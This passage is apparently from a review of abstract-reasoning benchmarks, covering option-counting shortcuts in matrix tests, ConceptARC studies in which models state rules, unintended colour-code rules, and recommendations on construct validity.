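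Formats without options have since become more common. Koch, Spinath and colleagues (2022), in *Development and Validation of the Open Matrices Item Bank*, released 220 free puzzles of this type after trying them on about 2,600 applicants to German medical schools. Weber, Jelen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking rule diversity in figural matrices*, report that scores on tests where people build the answer correlate at 0.13 to 0.32 with grades and level of education. Scores on good multiple-choice tests correlate with these measures at least as strongly, although the studies tested different groups of people.

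### Options that resist counting

Pallentin and colleagues kept the options but arranged them so that counting doesn't work. Their HeiQ test has 48 items, each with two or three rules. In a three-rule example, the eight options cover every combination of following and breaking the rules, which gives them the same balanced structure as I-RAVEN's. The idea goes back at least to 1967, when Louis Guttman and I. M. Schlesinger proposed building distractors systematically from combinations of right and wrong features. Half a century later, RAVEN's generator again produced option sets in which the answer could be found by counting.

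The abstract lists 767 participants, but the analysis covers 683, who solved 56% of the items on average. In a group of 76 people who took both tests, HeiQ scores correlated at 0.81 with scores on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. The HeiQ also predicted school grades better, with a correlation of 0.49 against 0.38 for Raven's test (ignoring the minus signs, since lower grades are better in Germany). The reported p-value for that difference is 0.048 from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.095. There was no version of the HeiQ with ordinary distractors, so the better prediction could be due to its rules or its greater length.

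People's scores on Raven's test and the HeiQ correlated at 0.81, even though counting can solve about half of the items in Raven's test and none in the HeiQ. If many people had relied on counting, the correlation should have been lower. So a serious flaw in an answer set can have little effect on how human test-takers rank, as long as few of them exploit it or those who do would have scored about the same anyway.

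A partial solution still helps when the answer options are balanced. Someone who works out two of the three rules has only two options left and a 50% chance of guessing right. This is also how Llama-3 could solve most I-RAVEN-X puzzles while failing at Arithmetic.

Some test designers add an option saying that no answer is correct. *Programming experience associated with neural efficiency during figural reasoning* describes a test of 21 matrices with six options each, including "none of the answer alternatives is correct", which is meant to discourage elimination. With this option, a person who has ruled out all the figures but one still has to check whether the last one is right. The option doesn't prevent counting, because a person can still pick the figure whose features appear most often among the options. Becker and colleagues also used an "all wrong" option, but they didn't compare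 puzzles with and without it, so its own effect remains unknown.

### From people to language models

The models in the 2023 experiments scored each option separately, so they couldn't count features across the options or look back and forth between them. They weren't doing constructive matching either, since they only had to rank the options, not produce an answer. Those two tasks can be very different. On five-rule puzzles, students who picked from a set of options were right far more often than students who had to build the answer.

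Turning a matrix into text also removes part of what makes it hard for people. Preuß and Preckel (2025), in *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Evaluate the Two-Process Theory of Matrix Reasoning*, describe two processes that a solver needs. The first is finding which elements correspond from cell to cell. The second is goal management, which means dealing with one rule at a time and remembering the partial results. Their analysis of 633 high-ability test-takers suggests that the first process is difficult mainly because of how the figures look. In a text puzzle, size is always the second number in the bracket, so the solver doesn't have to work out which elements correspond.

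Decomposition also takes over much of the goal management, which is substantial help, because each prompt contains a single attribute. Weber, Krieger and colleagues found that among people who build their answers, those who more often jumped to another rule before finishing the current one tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.54). GPT-3's score with decomposition therefore does not measure some of the skills that separate strong human solvers from weak ones.

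Decades of evidence that these tests are valid for people don't guarantee that a model's score on similar puzzles measures reasoning. All the correlations above describe differences between people, most of whom presumably try to solve the puzzles as intended. A model trained on thousands of RAVEN puzzles learns whatever raises its score, and the context-blind model learned almost nothing except the flaw in the options.

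The HeiQ's answer options cover the combinations of right and wrong features, so even a wrong choice shows which rules the person got right. Participants were right 92% of the time on the rule that a figure stays the same, but only 62% of the time on a rule that keeps the elements appearing in just one of the first two cells. Random choice would give 50% on the three-rule items. The same analysis of one-row choices on I-RAVEN would show whether models do better on constant attributes than on Distribute Three, as they should if they are using the incomplete row sensibly.

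### Giving people one row

Hu and colleagues called for testing people on the same shortened puzzles. Such a study would show whether a 36.8% score on Center with one row is remarkable. If people scored 50%, the obvious explanation would be that two items are very informative to anyone with ordinary expectations about patterns. The claim that nobody can solve the puzzle without its complete rows would then be wrong for people too. If people scored close to 12.5%, the models would have to be using something that people don't know or can't see, such as the length of the descriptions.

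I-RAVEN's answer sets would stop people from finding the answer by counting features, but people would still see all eight options together. To match the models' task, each participant could see the last row with one option filled in and rate how well it fits. Each of a puzzle's eight versions would go to different participants. The option with the highest average rating would count as the group's answer.

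Asking people what comes next without showing them any options would be even more informative. If 100 people each wrote down a number after "3, 4", researchers could directly compare people's prior with a model's by comparing the share of people who wrote each number with the probability the model gives it after the same prompt.

Half of the participants should first solve some complete puzzles to learn RAVEN's rules, while the others would have only their general expectations. If both groups did equally well on the incomplete rows, knowing the rules would add little, and a general prior would be enough to explain similar scores from a model. If only the practiced group beat chance, GPT-3 would be more likely to have learned something about Raven-style puzzles from its training data.

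## Right answers reached by unintended rules

Hu and colleagues recorded which option GPT-3 chose but never asked it for a rule, so a correct choice on a RAVEN puzzle could have come from the intended rule, a different rule that gives the same answer, or no rule at all. Researchers have tried to distinguish these cases on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of colored-grid puzzles, by having models state a rule along with each answer.

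This work uses a distinction from cognitive science between performance, which is what someone does on a test, and competence, which is the underlying ability the testers want to measure. Someone can score well without the ability or score badly despite having it.

### Asking for the rule

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle, or 480 test grids in total. A solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and has to make the same change to a test grid. There are no answer options, so the solver has to get every cell right.

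Three leading reasoning models of 2025 took the test: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They received the grids either as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each color, or as images. In some runs they could also write and run Python code. These are the shares of correct grids at medium reasoning effort:

| | Text | Images | Text, with Python | Images, with Python |
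|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 75.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 55.0% | 6.9% |
| People | – | 73.0% | – | – |

With text, o3 did slightly better than people in an earlier study, who saw images. But o3's score on the 480 grids has a standard error of about two points, and it is probably larger because the three test grids from each puzzle aren't independent.

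The researchers then sorted the stated rules by hand into three categories. A correct-intended rule uses the concept that the puzzle's designers had in mind. A correct-unintended rule fits all the examples but uses something else, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples. The sorting takes some judgment. When four people labeled the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed on an average of 84.8% of the labels.

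### Sorting shapes by color code

In one ConceptARC puzzle, the intended change is to remove the top and bottom shapes. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stands for their color, and remove the first two. An invented version, in which all the shapes are the same size, shows how such a rule can fit:

| Grid | Shapes from top to bottom | Left after removing top and bottom | Left after removing the two lowest codes |
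|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | blue (1), green (3), yellow (4), red (2) | green, yellow | green, yellow |
| Example 2 | yellow (4), cyan (8), magenta (6), green (3) | cyan, magenta | cyan, magenta |
| Test | orange (7), blue (1), red (2), green (3) | blue, red | orange, green |

Both rules fit all the examples and give different results only on the test grid. Gemini's rule also gave a wrong grid on the real puzzle. The color codes are arbitrary labels, so nobody who saw the puzzle as a picture could have come up with this rule.

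A solver that tries many rules can find a wrong one that fits the examples by accident. If the order of the shapes is random, the two lowest codes are at the top and bottom of a four-shape grid one time in six, and this happens in both examples one time in 36. If the solver tries 20 unrelated ways of picking two shapes, the chance that at least one fits both examples by luck is 1 − (35/36)²⁰, or 43%. A rule that fits both examples by luck would also produce the right test grid one time in six.

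Claude also got the right grid by luck on another puzzle, where the answer is the color in the middle. Its rule was to take the colors that appear least often and choose the one with the second-smallest code, or the only one if there is just one.

### Why accuracy is too high in text and too low in images

Beger and colleagues classified the three models' rules in the runs with Python. These are the rules that came with correct grids when the input was text (the human rules come from people who saw images):

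| | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 28% for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. Leaving out the human rules that nobody could classify raises the human figure to 9%, still much lower than any model's.

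The models also gave the intended rule with some wrong grids. Combining the two kinds of result leads to a different assessment of the models than accuracy alone. The last column and the text figures in the middle column are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Correct grid | Intended rule, whatever the grid | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57.3% | 55.0% |
| Gemini, text | 60.4% | 46.0% | 43.7% |
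| Claude, text | 55.0% | 57.5% | 44.2% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 40.0% | 20.4% |
| Gemini, images | 5.8% | 23.5% | 4.6% |
| Claude, images | 6.9% | 14.4% | 4.0% |
| People, images | 73.0% | unknown | 54% to 68% |

With text input, o3 produced far more correct grids than Claude, but both produced the intended rule equally often. About half of o3's lead comes from correct grids for which its rule was unintended or wrong, and the other half from applying the intended rule more reliably. Smaller repeat runs without Python gave a similar result, with o3 ahead by 13 points on grids and one point on intended rules.

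The comparison with people probably also reverses when an answer must have both a correct grid and the intended rule. People gave both about 66% of the time, assuming their unclassifiable rules were like the others, and o3 did so 55% of the time.

With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced a correct grid. A model can give the right rule, that the top and bottom shapes disappear, and still put a remaining shape one cell too far to the left. Beger and colleagues found such visual errors in 49% of o3's answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) also provides evidence that visual errors lower scores. Models did much better on abstract image puzzles when a separate first step turned the image into a written description. When a strong model wrote the descriptions, a weaker model did almost as well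 as the strong one did from the images alone.

Text removes this difficulty because it gives the model every cell exactly, so the model can carry out almost any rule it finds, including one that depends on color codes. Errors in drawing the answer explain only part of the low scores on images. o3 also found the intended rule less often with images than with text (40% against 57%), possibly because it misread the examples.

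These findings assume that the model used the rule it stated. The grid matched the rule in more than 90% of the checkable answers, but a model could still have written a matching rule after producing the grid. The same doubt applies to written reasoning. The rules also varied between runs. When each model answered the same 48 test grids three times, its rule got the same label all three times in only about 55% of cases. The percentages therefore describe general tendencies, and a single strange rule is weak evidence of how a model usually solves that puzzle.

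### More test grids for each puzzle

Testing on more grids can also expose an unintended rule, since a rule that works by coincidence should eventually fail. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts. They made 1,600 puzzles with three examples and ten test grids each, and gave them to eight models whose weights are public.

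The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids on 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23.2%. It would have solved all ten on about 63% of the puzzles if, on each puzzle, it had either applied the exact rule or got every grid wrong, and on about 1% if its correct answers had been spread at random over the grids.

The actual figure is between the two, which could mean that the model often used a rule that worked on only some of the grids. But occasional mistakes could also explain it. A model that applies the right rule but has a 10% chance of error on each grid would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

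So the study's results are consistent with Beger and colleagues' view that one correct grid is weak evidence that a model used the intended rule. The results don't show how common unintended rules are, because Mondorf and colleagues didn't ask the models for their rules or classify any.

Researchers recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity after it had read the examples, then checked which puzzles produced similar patterns. Puzzles with the same operation, such as recoloring or moving a shape, produced more similar patterns than puzzles with different operations in up to 73.4% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. At the same layer, the figure for the intended concepts was 64.5%.

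Mondorf and colleagues conclude that models form stable abstractions of operations. This is more favorable to the models than saying they follow rules about color codes, but both can be true. A model can recognize that a puzzle involves removing shapes and still use color codes to choose which ones to remove. The researchers haven't shown that the model uses these internal patterns to solve the puzzles, and they didn't compare it with people, who might also group the puzzles by operation.

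A smaller result fits the idea that few examples leave room for wrong rules. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small vision model on the puzzles from scratch. It solved all ten test grids on 2% of the puzzles when trained with three examples per puzzle, and on 58.3% when trained with 24. More training data usually helps for other reasons too, so the whole improvement can't be credited to ruling out wrong rules.

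A model that finds a correct rule may still fail to apply it. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on five further uses of each ARC rule. The models had to write the rule as a program, judge whether pairs of grids followed it, invent a new pair, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an output to an input. The share of puzzles on which a model passed all five tests was 25 to 52 percentage points lower than its ordinary accuracy.

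Some of that drop is inevitable, because five tasks give a model five chances to fail. A more telling result is that when models had written a correct program but then got another task wrong, only 21% of their wrong answers agreed with the program. Each task was a separate conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again each time and may have ended up with a different one.

### What the benchmark review recommends

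Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that construct validity requires separating benchmark results from capabilities. ConceptARC shows how large the gap between them can be. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and made eight recommendations for closing it, several of which apply directly to these puzzles.

Bean and colleagues recommend precisely defining the ability being measured. In their review, 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The meaning of "abstract reasoning" is also contested. If it means producing the right grid, o3 was slightly better than people, but if it means finding the concept a person would find, o3 was probably worse.

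They also recommend measuring only that ability, for example by testing side skills separately. Claude's score with text would have risen from 60.2% to 72.5% if the scoring had accepted grids in other readable formats, while the text scores of o3 and Gemini would have stayed the same. For images, a useful side test would be to have the model copy a grid, which requires accurate vision but not finding a rule.

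Another recommendation is to vary the input in ways that shouldn't matter. For example, shuffling the color codes would break Gemini's rule but not the intended one, "remove the top and bottom shapes."

Bean and colleagues also advise benchmark designers to analyze errors and check whether they come from the intended ability. Analyzing errors isn't enough on ConceptARC, because many of the unintended rules came with correct answers. For o3, 27% of the correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, and a study of only its wrong grids would have missed them.

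The recommendations come from reading the papers and from discussion among the reviewers. Bean and colleagues didn't test whether benchmarks that follow the recommendations support better conclusions.

### Which priors a test may allow

A solver can reason well and still reach its answer by an unintended rule. Any solver, including the toy solver for RAVEN, needs a prior to choose among the rules that fit. A test therefore has to allow some priors, and the dispute is about which ones to allow.

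ARC's creator, François Chollet, listed the knowledge that solving its puzzles should require. According to *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), solvers should need only the knowledge that the world contains objects, an understanding of small quantities, and basic geometry such as lines, symmetry and containment.

By that standard, much of what could help GPT-3 with one row is legitimate. Continuing "3, 4" with 5 takes only an understanding of small quantities. Choosing an option because its description is longest is different, because the length depends on how someone wrote the puzzle down.

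If a solver can answer a RAVEN puzzle using only the last row and reasonable expectations about numbers, a correct answer is weak evidence that it learned from examples, even though those expectations are a legitimate prior.

A text encoding can also bring in priors that the picture doesn't. ARC's digits give colors an order, and make some of them odd and others even. The published percentages for o3 allow a rough check of how much this matters. Among its rules that fit the examples, these shares were unintended:

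| Input to o3, medium effort | Unintended share of the rules that fit |
|---|---|
| Text | 34% |
| Images | 16% |
| Images, with Python | 32% |

The share of unintended rules rose almost to its level for text when the model could use Python, which let it turn an image back into numbers. This would be expected if many of the unintended rules come from the numbers themselves. But o3 found fewer fitting rules with images alone, and those may have come from easier puzzles, so the rise isn't proof.

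Training can strengthen the effect. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a model that used ARC's standard color codes in its reasoning even though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colors. When Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols, GPT-5.2's accuracy on ARC fell from about 79% to 65%, though unfamiliar symbols can lower scores for other reasons too.

RAVEN's numbers are less arbitrary, because larger and darker figures get larger numbers, so the order is also visible in the picture. The text adds precision. It's much easier to see that 20 and 30 make 50 than to see that one shade of gray is the sum of two others.

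The usual comparison may also favor people. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that ARC tests perceptual abstraction, and that a five-year-old has a 500-million-year evolutionary head start in vision. It seems arbitrary to let people use abilities that evolved but forbid a model to use what it learned from text.

Some researchers build in visual priors on purpose. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) treats the grids as images and reaches 60.4% on ARC with a model trained only on ARC data. This result is easy to interpret because the paper states which priors were added, whereas nobody can list the priors in GPT-3.

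The argument about evolution is a good reason not to call a model's priors cheating, but it doesn't make the model's scores comparable to a person's. If a person relies on vision and a model on number patterns, equal scores on the same puzzle can reflect different abilities, and the two may score very differently on another puzzle.

Priors can also hurt performance. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that on a newer benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games, the models kept treating the games as ones they knew, such as Tetris or Pong, and chose their moves accordingly.

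Asking a model to state its rule could show whether something similar happens on RAVEN. The test would prompt the model with "3, 4" alone, then with the complete rows added, and ask for the rule each time. If the complete rows require addition, making the answer 7, a model that still gives "add one each time" is relying on its prior even though the examples contradict it.
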